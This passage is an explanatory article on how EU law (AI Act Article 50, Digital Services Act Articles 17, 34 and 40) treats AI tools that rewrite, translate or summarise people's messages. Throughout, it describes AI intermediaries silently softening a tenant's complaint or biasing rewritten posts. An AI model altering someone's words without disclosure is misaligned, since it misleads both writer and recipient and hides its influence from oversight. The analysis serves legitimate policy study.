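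Both documents seem to discourage silent alteration, but an intermediary deals with several people whose intentions may conflict. The tenant wants her anger to come through, while the app's operator may have told the model to be respectful towards staff. A model that softens the letter follows the operator's instructions against the tenant's wishes. The rewriting tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues also showed that models don't always follow instructions, so a published rule can't replace an audit.

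### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union now requires some disclosure. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule in Article 50(2), so that rule now covers both old and new systems.

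The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The table applies the guidelines to AI intermediaries.

| What the AI does | What Article 50 requires, according to the guidelines |
| --- | --- |
| Translates a text | Usually nothing |
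| Corrects grammar or lightly polishes a text | Nothing |
| Summarizes a text | A machine-readable mark |
| Rewrites a text so that its style, structure and meaning change | A machine-readable mark |
| Corresponds with people as someone's agent | Disclosure that it is an AI, and on whose behalf it acts |
| Writes or alters a published text about a matter of public interest | A visible label, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

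The marks are meant for software, so a reader may need a detection tool to find out whether an AI produced a text. They also don't show what the AI changed. If the tenant's moderated letter carried a mark, the owner could find out that an AI had worked on it, but not that the original threatened a complaint to the council. The European Commission says that providers don't have to keep a full record of a text's origin and modifications.

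Article 50(2) also exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The guidelines call for a case-by-case judgment that considers meaning, style and intent, but they list AI translations among the examples that need no mark.

A translator that turns "I am filing a complaint" into "I may contact the council" has arguably altered the meaning substantially, and so no longer qualifies for the exception. But nobody would know without comparing the two texts, and a company that never compares them will have no reason to think its translations need a mark.

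Some chat messages may not need marking. The guidelines exclude very short outputs, such as single words. They also allow an exemption for real-time content that nobody records, if marking it isn't technically feasible and users know that an AI produced or altered it. Roblox's notice to players might therefore go beyond what the marking rule requires, depending on how Roblox stores its chats.

The visible label doesn't apply to personal correspondence or messages in a small, closed group, because the guidelines don't count them as published. On a newspaper's website, an AI summary of an article about a town council decision needs a label unless the paper reviews the summary and takes responsibility for it. A chatbot's news summary doesn't need one if only the person who asked for it can see it. Apple's summaries of news alerts share something with both examples, because each appears on one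 person's phone but many people may receive summaries of the same alert.

The exception for reviewed text ends if an AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved it. This is useful for news, where errors often appear after the newsroom has finished its work. The duty falls on whoever uses the AI, so a newspaper isn't responsible for a headline that a platform rewrites on its own.

When Article 50 requires companies to provide information, they can't hide it in terms of use or under layers of menus. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the national authority. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

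### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online services more broadly and has applied in full since February 2024. Its Article 17 comes closest to requiring an explanation for an altered message. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a company that stores users' content must give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts the visibility of something they posted because it considers the content illegal or against its terms.

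It is unclear whether rewriting counts as restricting visibility. The article lists removing content, disabling access to it and demoting it, but the word "including" before the list suggests that it isn't complete. Replacing a sentence also hides the original as effectively as deleting it. However, a company could reply that the post is still visible to everyone.

Whether the article applies also depends on the reason for the change. It fits Roblox's rephrasing of swearing fairly well, because swearing breaks the platform's rules. It doesn't fit a translator that softens complaints as a side effect of its training, because nobody decided that the complaints broke a rule. The article also concerns decisions by the company itself, so the duty might not apply if a volunteer community independently ran a bot that rewrote members' posts.

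Other parts of the Act cover only very large platforms and search engines, those averaging at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess (Article 34) and reduce systemic risks, including risks to freedom of expression, public debate and elections. They must also undergo independent audits (Article 37) and give researchers access to data (Article 40). The app in the tenant's building is far too small for any of these duties to apply.

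Researchers can get data from platforms in two ways, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. They can apply directly to a platform for data that is already public, such as a library of posts, or go through a vetting process for wider access. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, published in October 2025, sets out the procedures for the vetting process.

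Public data would seldom reveal an alteration, because it shows a post only after the AI has edited it. A researcher would need to compare the post with the writer's draft, which isn't public. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe vetted access to non-public data as a way to study systemic risks in the EU, so she would have to explain how altered posts contribute to such a risk. The platform would also need to have kept the drafts.

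Access is still difficult in practice. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that legal, technical and organizational barriers continue to hold back research. An auditor can't count on Article 40 to supply both versions of a message and will usually have to send her own test messages.

### Does the law leave a gap?

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that these laws are unlikely to prevent the kind of bias they found in AI rewrites, which they consider problematic but legal. They go through the main provisions that might apply:

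| Provision | What it requires | Why they doubt that it helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models must document how they tested them | It may not require tests for changes to users' opinions |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks | A biased edit probably doesn't count as one |
| AI Act, Annex III | Strict rules apply to AI intended to influence elections or voting | Writing tools aren't intended for this |
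| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Some published text needs a label | It covers only text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large platforms must assess systemic risks | Nobody has yet shown that biased edits harm public debate or voting |

They also doubt that the EU would enforce the rules firmly, because large technology companies oppose them. They cite a report that platforms had dropped a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body for researchers' access to data. Sandra Wachter, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford that AI-mediated communication is a way of influencing opinions that "the law has yet to catch up with".

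The Commission doesn't seem to have replied directly, but its guidelines weaken parts of the argument. The paper describes the AI Act as not yet in force, but the Act entered into force in August 2024 and Article 50 now applies. The paper mentions the marking rule only in a footnote. Under the guidelines, an AI rewrite that changes a post's meaning needs a mark, even if the writer only asked the AI to improve the post. This would make AI involvement easier to detect, but wouldn't show which way the AI had shifted the post's meaning.

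The argument about Article 34 may also be too pessimistic. The European Commission says the risks platforms must assess include "actual or foreseeable" harm to public debate and elections. Under that wording, a platform might have to consider biased rewriting before anyone has proved that it changed a vote. An audit showing that a platform's tool consistently pushed posts towards one candidate would make it harder for the company to call the harm unforeseeable.

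The gap is much clearer for private messages, because none of these provisions requires the app to show the owner what the tenant wrote. A softened complaint about heating isn't published, has little to do with elections and may pass through a translator whose output needs no mark. Consumer law might help in some cases, because the EU prohibits companies from misleading consumers about the main characteristics of a service. If an app promised accurate translation while a filter removed accusations against staff, the tenant could argue that its maker had misled her, but she would need both versions of the letter to prove it.
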